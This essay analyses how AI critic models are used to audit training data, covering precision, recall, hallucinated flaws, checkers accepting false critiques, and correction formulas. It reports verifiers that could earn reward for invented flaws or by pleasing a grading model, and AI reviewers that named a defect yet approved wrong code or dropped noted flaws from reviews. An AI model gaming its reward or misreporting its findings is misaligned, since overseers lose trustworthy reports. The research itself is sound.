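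The correction depends on accurate inputs. Suppose the company measures $c_0$ by giving its checkers 100 critiques that it knows to be hallucinated, and the checkers accept 10. The 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. At 10% prevalence, the corrected rate would be 6.9% if $c_0$ were 4%, and 2.8% if it were 16%. A test of 100 critiques is too small to show whether the critic found errors in 3% of the answers or in 7%. Dobi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own labels, and put most of their checking effort into posts that don't break the rules.

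A small gap between $c_1$ and $c_0$ is worse, because the gap is the denominator of the correction formula. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected estimate becomes unstable when this denominator is small. If checkers confirm 60% of real flaws and 40% of hallucinated ones, then with 320 reviewed flags and a true precision of 15.6%, sampling error in the confirmation share alone gives a margin of about 27 percentage points on the corrected precision, compared with about 6 points for the better checkers. If $c_1$ and $c_0$ are equal, the formula divides by zero, as it should, because the checkers' verdicts then carry no information.

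The corrected precision is negative when $v$ is smaller than $c_0$. This can happen by chance in a small audit, but in a large one it means the company measured $c_0$ on critiques that were more persuasive than the ones in the audit.

Pinterest's team normally reports the uncorrected figure and applies the correction when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. Here the equivalent of their false-positive rate is $a \times c_0$, which is 3%. That is more than 40% of the measured 7.2%, far above their threshold, so an audit with numbers like these needs the correction.

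### A rejected critique does not clear the answer

We have assumed so far that when a critic flags a faulty answer, it points to the real error. But a critic may flag a drug's name, which is correct, in an answer that gives the wrong maximum dose, and a careful checker will reject that critique.

Suppose that in 10 of the 50 faulty answers the critic flags, the critique doesn't name a real error. Perfect checkers then confirm 40 answers and reject 280. The confirmed-error rate falls from 5% to 4%, which is still a floor on the true error rate, but a lower one. The number of remaining errors rises from 50 to 60, made up of the 50 the critic never flagged and 10 among the rejected flags. The correction now recovers the share of flagged answers whose critique names a real error, 40 of 320, rather than the critic's precision, 50 of 320. The 280 rejected answers can't be assumed clean, because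 the checkers judged the complaint and may not have read the rest of the answer closely.

Counting claims instead of answers can give a different precision. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) connects the two with the rule that one substantial error invalidates a solution, even if every other claim about it is wrong. Suppose 10 flagged answers have four claims each, and 8 of the 40 claims are right. Precision by claim is 20%. Precision by answer is also 20% if the eight correct claims all concern two answers, but 80% if they are spread over eight answers.

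Peer review illustrates how far the share of criticisms that are good can differ from the share of papers that receive at least one good criticism. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. A reviewer built on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether its criticisms were correct, significant and well supported. The AI reviewers in the study wrote about four criticisms per paper. If each criticism had an independent 60% chance of passing, about 97% of papers would get at least one good criticism.

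More comments in a critique also make a checker more likely to accept a hallucinated flaw. If a checker accepts each hallucinated flaw with a probability of 10%, and a critique of a sound answer contains four of them, the chance of accepting at least one is $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%. OpenAI's critic with the added search averaged four comments per critique; the plain version used in the audit was more concise. A $c_0$ measured on single comments is therefore too low for whole critiques, so a company has to measure it on critiques as long as the ones its checkers will see.

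Published precision figures are often calculated per claim. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker reported 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, about five per paper, and the researchers judged each one separately. They chose the 60 from papers where the checker had flagged at least one possibly substantive mistake, so the measured precision applies to that group and not to all the papers. Zhang and colleagues used three units in their chatbot study (recurring patterns, individual defects and whole conversations) and declined to combine the results into a single recall figure.

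Counting individual errors instead of faulty answers still gives only a lower bound. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) considers manufactured items that can each have several defects, and an inspector who spots each defect with a fixed probability. The inspector's counts determine only the average number of defects multiplied by the probability of spotting one, which is the same product as $s\,p$ with defects in place of faulty answers.

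### Where "substantial" begins

All of these quantities depend on which errors count. Suppose that the 1,000 answers contain 40 with a serious error, 60 with a moderate one and 200 with only a trivial one, while 700 have no fault. The critic flags 24, 26, 80 and 190 of them respectively, which adds up to the familiar 320. With perfect checkers, three definitions of an error give three sets of results:

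| What counts as an error | Prevalence | Recall | False-flag rate | Confirmation share | Confirmed-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious only | 4% | 60% | 31% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Serious or moderate | 10% | 50% | 30% | 15.6% | 5.0% |
| Any real flaw | 30% | 43% | 27% | 40.6% | 13.0% |

The answers and the critic's output are identical in every row, but only the flag rate stays constant; the confirmation share varies by a factor of more than five. A company that reports a confirmation share of 40% and one that reports 8% may have equally good critics and equally faulty data.

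There is no neutral threshold for how serious a flaw must be to count as an error. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* notes that a minor error may be acceptable in a proof sketch but cause a severe accident in a production system. Kim and colleagues at least made their threshold visible by asking the scientists first whether a criticism was correct and then how much it mattered, on a three-level scale. An audit that recorded these two judgements separately could report its results at several thresholds, which can't be done afterwards if it recorded only a single yes or no.

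Checkers also sometimes count nitpicks as errors. If only serious or moderate flaws qualify, the critic's 270 flags on sound answers consist of 80 nitpicks and 190 hallucinated flaws. Checkers are probably more likely to accept a nitpick than a hallucinated flaw, because the fault exists and they only have to misjudge its importance. Dobi and colleagues found something similar at Pinterest, where the posts that the model wrongly labelled were usually borderline and rarely harmless.

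If checkers accept 10% of the hallucinated flaws and 40% of the nitpicks, they wrongly confirm 19 + 32 = 51 answers. With the 45 real errors, the confirmed-error rate is 9.6%. This is close to the true 10% only by luck, since more than half of the confirmed answers contain no substantial error. A company that applied the correction with a $c_0$ of 10%, measured on hallucinated flaws alone, would get 8%, when the critic really found 5%. To get 5%, it would have to measure $c_0$ on both hallucinated flaws and nitpicks, in the proportion the critic produces them.

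## How many of the reported flaws are invented, and who can tell?

Critics invent enough flaws that people have to check their reports, and the checkers don't catch every invented flaw. In a 2026 study, scientists judged 14% to 18% of the criticisms that three AI reviewers made of research papers to be wrong or unclear. OpenAI's 2024 study found that critics invented many more problems than human reviewers did. Newer methods try to lower the rate, mostly by requiring a second model or a piece of evidence to support each claim. No published experiment appears to measure how often the people who rate training data accept an invented flaw in a sound answer, although auditors need that number to correct their results. A company could measure it by giving its checkers critiques that report invented flaws in answers it knows are sound.

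### How often critics invent flaws

OpenAI's contractors scored whether each critique contained at least one nitpick and, separately, whether it contained at least one "fake problem" (a hallucinated flaw). A score of 1 meant no, 4 meant unsure and 7 meant yes. The contractors didn't know whether a person or a model had written each critique.

McAleese and colleagues found that people working alone produced the fewest nitpicks and hallucinated flaws. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts produced more, CriticGPT alone more still, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI had only prompted to act as a critic, the most. CriticGPT's training therefore helped, but the researchers still describe the absolute rate as "quite high".

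The most important result for an audit is that contractors missed some of CriticGPT's invented flaws even though they could run the code. They deleted many of its comments, so they evidently recognised some inventions, but their edited critiques still contained more nitpicks and fake problems than critiques that people wrote from scratch.

These results don't carry over directly to data rated flawless, for two reasons. First, the form records whether a critique contains at least one fake problem, so a long critique fails more easily than a short one. If each comment independently had a 15% chance of being invented, 48% of critiques with four comments would contain an invention, and 62% of those with six. ChatGPT tended to write longer critiques than CriticGPT, which may explain part of its worse result. Second, every answer in this comparison contained a real fault, because OpenAI chose code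 that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear problem. Answers rated flawless usually have no substantial fault, so a critic's comments on them are usually nitpicks or inventions. CriticGPT had trained mostly on code with planted bugs, and its share of invented flaws was probably higher in the audit than in this test.

Kim and colleagues give exact figures for newer models, though for scientific papers and not chat answers. Their scientists counted a criticism as correct if the problem really existed in the paper and the reviewer had stated it clearly. These are the averages over papers:

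| Reviewer | Correct | Wrong or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 18.1% |
| Worst-rated human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 20.9% |

The models could read each paper's code and supplementary files and search the web. The researchers allowed them at most five criticisms per paper, which discouraged padding. Most of their wrong criticisms came from not knowing the conventions of a narrow subfield, losing track of material spread over long papers, or exaggerating minor issues.

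Of the criticisms that only an AI reviewer raised, 81.8% were correct, compared with 84.4% of the AI criticisms that a human reviewer had also raised, a difference small enough to be chance. This is mildly encouraging for an audit of approved answers, where every useful flag is something the first rater didn't raise. But nearly every manuscript submitted to a journal has something wrong with it, and most answers rated flawless probably don't, so I wouldn't expect a precision above 80% in such an audit.

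### Trading invented flaws against caught bugs

Among the models OpenAI tested, those that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, both planted and naturally occurring. A critic that comments only on obvious faults is usually right but misses subtle errors, while one that comments on anything suspicious reports more real errors and more invented ones. A low rate of invented flaws is therefore weak evidence that a critic is good, since a critic that never commented would have a rate of zero.

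Force Sampling Beam Search, the search step that OpenAI added to CriticGPT, lets a company choose a point on this trade-off without retraining the critic:

1. The program begins a critique with the marker that opens a quotation from the answer. This forces the critic to pick a passage and comment on it. The program samples four such beginnings.
2. The reward model scores them, and the program keeps the best two.
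3. The program adds another opening marker to each of the two and samples four continuations of each, which gives eight longer critiques.
4. It repeats the scoring and the continuing until it has completed four rounds. The total is 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques.
5. From all 28, it picks the critique with the highest value of $r + \lambda n$, where $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of quoted passages with comments and $\lambda$ is the bonus for each one.

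Suppose one critique has two comments and a reward of 1.0, and another has four comments and a reward of 0.7. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the shorter critique scores higher, 1.2 to 1.1. With a bonus of 0.2, the longer one does, 1.5 to 1.4. OpenAI tried four bonus levels, at which CriticGPT averaged two, three, four and five comments.

The search can't make up for a poor critic. When the researchers applied it to ChatGPT, the critiques became more comprehensive but never reached high precision. The researchers also don't know which bonus is best for producing training data. To find out, they would have to collect ratings and train an assistant separately at each setting, which they considered too expensive.

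The reward model can also rank answers for checking. When OpenAI sent contractors the answers whose critiques had scored highest, they confirmed more problems and saw fewer hallucinated flaws. This makes sense because the reward model was trained on the judgments of contractors who were told to favour accurate critiques. But those judgments reflected what contractors believed to be accurate, so an invented flaw that reliably fools contractors would also score highly, and the people checking it would probably accept it too. Some of the improvement in the hit rate could therefore be false acceptance, and OpenAI didn't report a test that would distinguish this from real improvement.

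### Checking the critic with another model

A critic can also learn to invent flaws from the way its developers reward it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a critic for mathematical proofs, which they call a verifier. It lists the problems it finds in a proof and then gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatal flaw. Mathematicians had scored a set of proofs on the same scale, and the training rewarded the verifier for matching them:

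$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

Here $s'$ is the verifier's score and $s$ is the expert's. The formula doesn't depend on the problems the verifier lists. Suppose an expert gave a proof 0.5 because step 7 lacks a justification. A verifier that invents a sign error in step 2 and scores the proof 0.5 gets the full reward of 1. A verifier that finds the gap in step 7 but considers it fatal and scores the proof 0 gets only 0.5.

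To address this, DeepSeek trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported issues exist and whether they justify the score. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses on these points, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their grades. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. If the meta-verifier gives the analysis with the imaginary sign error a 0, its reward falls from 1 to 0, and the analysis that found the real gap now gets the higher reward.

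On proofs held back from training, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier gave these grades, and the verifier had just been trained to earn high grades from it. Part of the rise may have come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier grades highly, rather than learning to invent fewer flaws. Grades from the mathematicians would have settled this.

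Shao and colleagues then replaced human annotators entirely in the last two rounds of training. They generated several analyses of each proof and had the meta-verifier assess each analysis several times, counting a reported problem only if a majority of the assessments confirmed it. They argue that checking a reported issue is easier than finding one. They also report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure.

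Voting helps only if the mistakes are independent. If the meta-verifier accepts a given invention 30% of the time, a majority of five independent assessments accepts it about 16% of the time. But the same model may accept a plausible falsehood in nearly every assessment, and then five votes filter out little more than one would. A company that put such a filter between its critic and its human checkers would save a lot of checking, but it would have to measure $c_0$, the probability that a checker confirms a hallucinated flaw, after the filter, because the inventions that pass are likely to be the convincing ones.

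### Critiques that carry their own evidence

Tools can help a critic invent fewer flaws by letting it check whether a suspected flaw is real. Trębacz and colleagues had people grade automatic reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could see the whole code base and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

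A stricter approach is to ignore any critique without proof. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, propose this for comparing models on problems that people can no longer grade. Each critique must include a "witness", such as a counterexample, a failing test or a specific wrong step, which a person can check by reading a small part of the answer. The checker upholds the claim, rejects it or leaves it unresolved.

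The path "/safedir_private/passwords.txt" would be a witness for the file-path function that OpenAI used to illustrate CriticGPT. Anyone can call the function with that path and see that it opens a file it should refuse to open, without understanding the rest of the code. If all critiques came with evidence like this, and checkers tested it properly, $c_0$ would be close to zero.

A witness proves that a flaw exists, but not that it matters. The nitpick about that same function opening files only for reading could come with a valid demonstration. The rule also lowers recall, because it discards real errors that the critic flags but can't prove. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a witness shows only that the answer survived scrutiny. They tested the method on mathematics and expect it to work best where wrong answers leave evidence that can be checked. Much of ChatGPT's training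 data isn't like that. A reliable source can show that a date is wrong, but nothing comparable proves that advice about a difficult conversation is bad.

### Can people recognise an invented flaw?

One of OpenAI's published examples shows how much a checker may need to know. The task was to write two Python functions, one that encrypts a string with a secret key and one that decrypts it. The human-written solution throws away the authentication tag, a short value that lets the recipient detect tampering. CriticGPT correctly pointed this out. Someone could alter the encrypted message, and the decrypting function would return the altered text without warning.

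CriticGPT also objected that the code imports its encryption library as "Crypto" instead of the library's preferred name, "Cryptodome", and so risks a clash with an outdated and insecure library. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug, but don't say which. It is almost certainly this one, because the library installs as "Crypto" by default and "Cryptodome" is used by a separately packaged version. But the comment is half true, because a clash could happen if the outdated library is on the same machine. A checker who didn't know the library would see a specific security warning next to another warning that was correct.

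OpenAI's contractors disagreed on questions without a reference bug, including whether a critique contained nitpicks. The comparison of nitpicks between humans and critics therefore depends on a judgement they made inconsistently.

Subject experts also disagree about which criticisms are wrong. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a second scientist independently judged 908 of the criticisms and agreed with the first on correctness 85.8% of the time. But most criticisms were correct, so two people who approved most of them at random would also agree often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was only 0.28. The researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided answers and was 0.82.

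An audit depends on how well people agree about the bad criticisms in particular. If both experts rejected the same share of criticisms, the 85.8% and the 0.28 imply that each rejected about 11%, and that both rejected the same one only about 4% of the time. When one expert rejected a criticism, the other would therefore have rejected it only a little over a third of the time. Agreement on how much a correct criticism mattered was 59.9% on a three-level scale, so separating nitpicks from substantial flaws seems no easier.

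### Did OpenAI's labelers accept bad critiques?

An earlier OpenAI study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), examined whether critiques mislead the people who read them. Labelers read a summary of one aspect of a text and wrote as many different criticisms of it as they could. In the assisted condition, they also saw eight model-written critiques, with duplicates removed, and could adopt any of them with a click. The model wrote critiques even when the summary was perfect.

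Labelers criticised 54% of model-written summaries without assistance and 78% with it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. They may have criticised more summaries because they noticed real flaws they would otherwise have missed, or because they adopted bad critiques of good summaries.

To separate these explanations, the researchers had labelers write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-spot flaw, and record the flaw. A second group of labelers criticised these summaries with or without assistance. Each summary's writer then checked whether the second group had found the intended flaw and judged whether their other criticisms were valid.

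| | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Intended flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Criticisms the author judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The experiment gives good evidence that critiques helped people find errors that certainly existed. The 18-percentage-point gap is about two and a half times its standard error. Assistance also didn't noticeably raise the proportion of bad criticisms, as it would have if labelers had accepted the model's suggestions indiscriminately.

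But the number of invalid criticisms rose. If 0.62 valid criticisms make up 73% of the total, there were about 0.23 invalid ones per summary without assistance. The same calculation gives about 0.39 with assistance. That increase matters in an audit even if the proportion is stable, because a single accepted flaw is enough to lower an answer's rating.

The test also can't show how people respond to critiques of sound answers, because every summary in it contained a deliberate flaw. The rise from 54% to 78% came from criticisms of ordinary model-written summaries, and nobody checked those criticisms. If the same shares of them were valid, and each criticised summary had just one criticism, labelers would have made a valid criticism of 39% of summaries without assistance and 55% with it, a true increase of 16 points instead of 24. But the valid shares were probably lower, because some ordinary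 summaries had nothing wrong with them.

The authors were imperfect judges as well. They came from the same pool of labelers, and they may have been reluctant to accept criticism of the parts they had written honestly. They also judged whether a criticism was valid, not whether it was important. Assistance increased minor criticisms the most, and an audit would count many of those as nitpicks.

### Newer experiments on accepting wrong AI advice

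OpenAI didn't say how often hallucinated flaws lead its trainers to make labelling mistakes. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest this depends a lot on what the checkers see.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences from Google's Gemini models were accurate, with help from an AI fact-checker. They varied which parts of the fact-checker's output each group saw. They focused on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident and gave the right verdict about 60% of the time.

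When the fact-checker had judged a sentence correctly, unassisted raters were right 71.3% of the time, and raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdicts were right 86% of the time. When it had judged wrongly, raters who saw all three did significantly worse than unassisted raters, even though the instructions repeatedly warned them that the AI could be misleading. Raters who saw just the search results and quoted evidence were right only 79.3% of the time when the fact-checker was right, but did no worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

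A critique resembles the version with reasoning and verdicts because it contains both a claim that a flaw exists and an explanation. Checkers who see the whole critique will therefore probably confirm more real flaws, but also more invented ones. It might be better to show them the quoted passage and a relevant source, and let them decide what is wrong. This is a guess, since Jain and colleagues tested verdicts on single sentences, and the fact-checker's mistakes included approving false sentences as well as rejecting true ones.

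The effect also changed as the raters gained experience. In a later round, with more experienced raters from the same pool, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence alone no longer helped, and the output that included verdicts and confidence scores now made raters less accurate overall. A company that measured $c_0$ only when its checkers were new would have an outdated number a few months later.

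*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows a similar asymmetry. When people saw a model's two leading answers to a question, their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right. On questions the model had got wrong, the change wasn't statistically significant, and people adopted a wrong AI answer more often than not.

People can also favour the answer under review. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was usually but not always correct. After researching its answers online, the participants became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. This bias could make checkers in an audit reject correct critiques, because they start from an answer that someone has already rated flawless. That would lower $c_1$, the probability that a checker confirms a real flaw. In a separate experiment,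 Recchia and colleagues found that reading arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. An audit could similarly pair each critique with a defence of the answer.

*Think Before You Accept* (2026) comes closest to testing false acceptance. The researchers gave students deliberately flawed AI suggestions for improving a text and asked some of them to justify in writing why they accepted or rejected each one. Students who accepted a flawed suggestion most often gave a vague endorsement, and some repeated the AI's own rationale. Students who rejected a suggestion with faulty logic mostly identified the fault, but when a suggestion contained a fabricated claim, they paid limited attention to whether it was true. Hallucinated flaws often involve fabricated claims, like CriticGPT's claim about the library's preferred name.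 If checkers resemble these students, asking them to explain each confirmation would help a company spot unreliable ones by looking for explanations that only restate the critique.

### Two controls for false acceptance

In the test suggested earlier for OpenAI's audit, some checkers rate flagged answers without seeing the critiques. If the company splits the answers at random between these checkers and those who see the critiques, any difference in how often the two groups mark answers down comes from the critiques.

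The control measures how much the critiques change people's verdicts, but not whether they improve them. In the hypothetical audit from earlier, the critic flags 320 answers, of which 50 are faulty, and checkers who see the critiques confirm 45 real errors and wrongly mark down 27 sound answers. Suppose that without critiques the same checkers would find 20 of the errors and wrongly mark down 8 sound answers. The company would see 72 answers marked down with critiques and 28 without, but it couldn't tell that 25 of the extra 44 were real errors and 19 were sound answers.

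**Invented critiques of sound answers.** To measure false acceptance directly, the company needs answers it knows are sound. It could have several experts check a few hundred answers without a time limit, or choose tasks where correctness is easy to establish. It then runs the critic on these answers. Any substantial flaw the critic reports must be invented, so the company mixes these critiques into the checkers' normal work and measures the share they accept. That share is $c_0$ in the correction formula.

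*Tailored to you* (2026) used a similar design for a different purpose, to measure over-reliance. Participants listed alternative uses for an object and could copy AI suggestions, of which ten were impossible and ten were plausible. The researchers counted the impossible suggestions that people submitted.

If the critic invents too few flaws, the company can create false critiques deliberately. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes prompts that have a language model take a correct human critique of a video caption and introduce one type of error at a time. In an audit, this method would produce false critiques that look like real ones. The critic's own invented flaws are still preferable, because checkers may find edited critiques easier or harder to recognize as false than the critic's own.

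If $c_0$ is about 10%, the control needs about 860 invented critiques to measure it to within 2 percentage points either way. Adding them to an audit with 5,000 flags, 84% of which already fall on sound answers, would raise that share only to about 87%, so the checkers wouldn't notice an unusual run of bad critiques. Adding them to an audit with 320 flags would raise the share to 96%, and checkers who keep seeing bad critiques may well become more suspicious than they would be in the real audit.

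The hardest part is making sure that the control answers are sound, since a top rating isn't enough. If 5% of the supposedly invented critiques point to real errors, and checkers confirm 90% of those and 10% of the rest, the measured $c_0$ would be 14% instead of 10%. With the 22.5% confirmation share from the hypothetical audit, the corrected estimate of how many answers contain an error the critic found would fall from 5% to 3.6%. To catch this, the company can have experts re-examine every control answer whose critique the checkers accepted, which at these rates is about 120 of the 860.

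## Which errors do critics miss?

Critics probably miss a larger share of the errors in answers rated flawless than of the errors in test sets. Raters have already removed the most obvious errors, and the critic may rarely have seen the remaining kinds in training. Some tasks are also too hard for the critic, and it doesn't always report the errors it can detect. No published test appears to directly measure recall, the share of errors caught, on such answers. In the 2026 tests on known errors, the best system caught about 25% to 71% of them, depending on the test. For an audit, the same confirmed-error rate implies almost three times as many errors at 25% recall as at 71%.

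### Errors that have already passed a person

Suppose a model writes 200 faulty answers, half with an obvious error and half with a subtle one. Raters catch 80 of the obvious errors and 20 of the subtle ones, and call the other 100 answers flawless. A critic then reads all 200 and catches 90% of the obvious errors and 40% of the subtle ones.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Critic finds | Recall |
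|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the raters marked down | 80 | 20 | 80 | 80% |
| Answers the raters called flawless | 20 | 80 | 50 | 50% |

A critic might find 80% of the errors that human raters catch but only 50% of the errors they miss. If 100 of the answers that raters called flawless were faulty, an audit using this critic would confirm 50 of them. A company that had measured the critic's recall only on errors its raters caught would divide 50 by 0.8 and estimate that about 63 answers were faulty.

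The recall drops only because the critic and the raters tend to miss the same errors. If their weak spots were unrelated, both rows would show the same recall. The real overlap is probably between these two cases, since CriticGPT caught many planted bugs that contractors missed.

McAleese and colleagues tested their critics on two sets of code with known bugs. The "human detected" set came from ordinary ChatGPT answers that a rater had scored low for a clear problem, and the "human inserted" set contained the planted bugs. The detected bugs were easier to catch, since contractors who reviewed them wrote comprehensive critiques more often. They were also less severe on average.

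Neither set represents the errors that nobody noticed, which are both natural and hard to see, at least for the person who approved the answer. The detected bugs are natural, but somebody caught every one of them, while the planted bugs are hard to find but invented.

Bugs in code that a software project has already accepted are more like the errors that human raters miss. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) took known bugs from open-source Python projects and traced each one to the pull request (a proposed code change) that seemed to have introduced it. The projects had merged these changes, so the bugs had survived whatever review took place. The researchers ran eight AI reviewers, built from four models, on 174 of the changes. The best two, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini and revised their own reviews, found the known bug in about a third of cases. Google's commercial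 Gemini Code Assist found it in 8.1%, although the language models that judged the reviews considered 78% of its comments useful, so a critic can write mostly useful comments and still miss most errors.

The one-third figure could be too high or too low for bugs that are still unnoticed. Somebody eventually found each bug the researchers used, and a language model had discarded those it classified as impossible for a reviewer to infer from the code. On the other hand, the researchers traced the bugs through the lines that a later fix changed, and the last change to those lines doesn't always introduce the bug.

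GPT-5.2 found a larger share of the high-severity bugs (45.8%) than of the medium-severity ones (27.0%). If raters also catch severe errors more often, the errors left in approved data are milder on average and so harder for critics to find.

### What planted errors measure

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of models and two commercial reviewing tools. GPT-5.5 found the most errors, 71, and the weakest tool found 30. Together, the systems found 93.

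The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. Omissions may be especially hard to catch for critics like CriticGPT that attach every comment to a quotation, because an answer that leaves out something like a deadline may contain no wrong sentence to quote. The critic could still attach a comment to a nearby sentence, but only if it detected the omission.

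The 71% depends as much on the errors as on the critic. Litvak's first set of errors was so basic that the models scored near the maximum, so he made the errors harder, partly by deleting text instead of inserting mistakes. He also didn't check whether the systems' other comments were right. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 50 per paper, to find those 71 errors. People couldn't check that many comments on every answer in a large audit.

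Other tests on planted errors gave very different results. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in machine-learning papers and had two older open-weight models review the papers. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the claims. The best reviewer in *ProReviewer* (2026) found 27% of the errors in 115 papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest systems found 57% to 73% of even the subtle errors, while two open-weight reviewers found almost none.

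In that last test, nearly every system found more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. This supports the assumption behind the 80% and 50% in the invented example, that a critic's average recall is lower on the errors left after raters remove the blatant ones. Recall also varies between tests, so a company can't divide its confirmed-error rate by a recall figure from someone else's test.

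### Critics look for what training rewarded

CriticGPT trained mostly on planted bugs, and it became better at finding those than at finding ChatGPT's own bugs. McAleese and colleagues report that the "RL only" version learned to omit many types of error that were rarer among the planted bugs, but they don't say which types. Contractors who edit working code might, for example, often plant a wrong comparison but seldom a misreading of what the user wanted. Comments about misread requests would then rarely earn a reward, and the critic would learn to stop making them.

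This is a serious concern for OpenAI's audit, which mostly covered answers unrelated to code. The audit found hundreds of errors, so some of the critic's skill carried over, but we can't tell from those errors which types the critic had learned to ignore.

The "RL only" version could also catch fewer natural bugs than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues attribute this partly to its caution and partly to its having been trained with less computing power. When they compared CriticGPT with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall. Training on planted bugs therefore seems to have improved recall overall but reduced it for the types of bug that the planted ones rarely covered.

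OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall in its newer code reviewer to avoid false alarms, though Trębacz and colleagues describe the loss as modest. Developers can instruct the model to report only the most certain and critical issues, or to share as many findings as possible. A company auditing its training data could choose the second instruction to favour recall, but would then have more flags to check.

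People checking a critic's comments reject some that point to real errors. In a talk about the same reviewer, Trębacz said that even experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on other people's code. Several times she thought a comment on her own old code was wrong, and realised only after an hour of digging that it was right. A contractor with ten minutes would probably have rejected those comments, leaving the errors in the data.

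### Detecting a bad answer without naming the flaw

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad and still be unable to say what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap in 2022, using models that they had trained to write answers, judge whether an answer contained a flaw, and write critiques. The measurement went as follows:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
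2. The model scores each answer for how likely it is to contain a flaw, and the researchers keep the one with the better score.
3. Separately, the model writes a critique of each answer. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less severe criticism.
4. The researchers compare the quality of the answers kept in steps 2 and 3.

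If step 2 picks better answers than step 3, the model's scores contain information that its critiques don't.

Critiques did worse than the scores for summaries and for a type of logic puzzle called 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, the model has to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds, and a valid critique has to name a clause that fails. A model can have a fair idea that a solution is wrong without knowing which clause fails. Critiques did better than the scores for adding six-digit numbers and for reading comprehension. The gap for summaries stayed about the same size as the models got larger.

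The gap could come from something other than flaws the model has detected. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might recognise a particular labeler's writing style and predict that this person's summaries tend to be weak. That would improve its scores without giving it anything to put in a critique.

A 2024 OpenAI study by McAleese and colleagues provides a counterexample. The researchers looked at the 10% of cases in which the largest of their classifiers for spotting edited code was most confidently wrong. Their critics still caught the planted bug in about 54% of those cases. A critic can therefore name flaws that a classifier built from the same kind of model misses, so the classifier's accuracy isn't a ceiling on the critic's recall. The researchers tentatively concluded that training such a classifier doesn't bring out all of the model's knowledge. The result doesn't show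 that critics report every flaw they can detect, because the classifier may have been right in many cases where the critic said nothing.

Newer reviewers sometimes record a flaw but don't report it. The failure analysis in *ProReviewer* includes errors that the system noted in its working log but left out of the final review.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, also found many cases where an AI reviewer described a defect but still accepted the work. They used 90 patches (code changes that fix a reported issue) that AI agents had written for the web framework Django. All of them had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check by the researchers. These patches resemble data that human raters called flawless, except that a weak set of tests did the rating. Three sizes of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 reviewed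 each patch at three levels of effort, and accepted a wrong patch 290 times. In 111 of those reviews, the written feedback named the defect that made the patch wrong.

An audit could recover such errors by counting every problem the critic mentions, whatever its final verdict, but this would leave more nitpicks to check. Some of the 111 acceptances may also have been reasonable. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, a language model judged that the issue didn't require the behaviour the stricter test checked, so the reviewer may have seen the defect and decided it was outside the task. Language models also did the coding behind the 111, and no person validated it.

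### Hard tasks and short reviews

OpenAI also tested its critics on programming competition problems, where a test suite shows which solutions are correct. McAleese and colleagues sampled ChatGPT solutions to each problem until they had pairs with one correct and one incorrect solution. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution without running the code, and some saw a critique of each solution.

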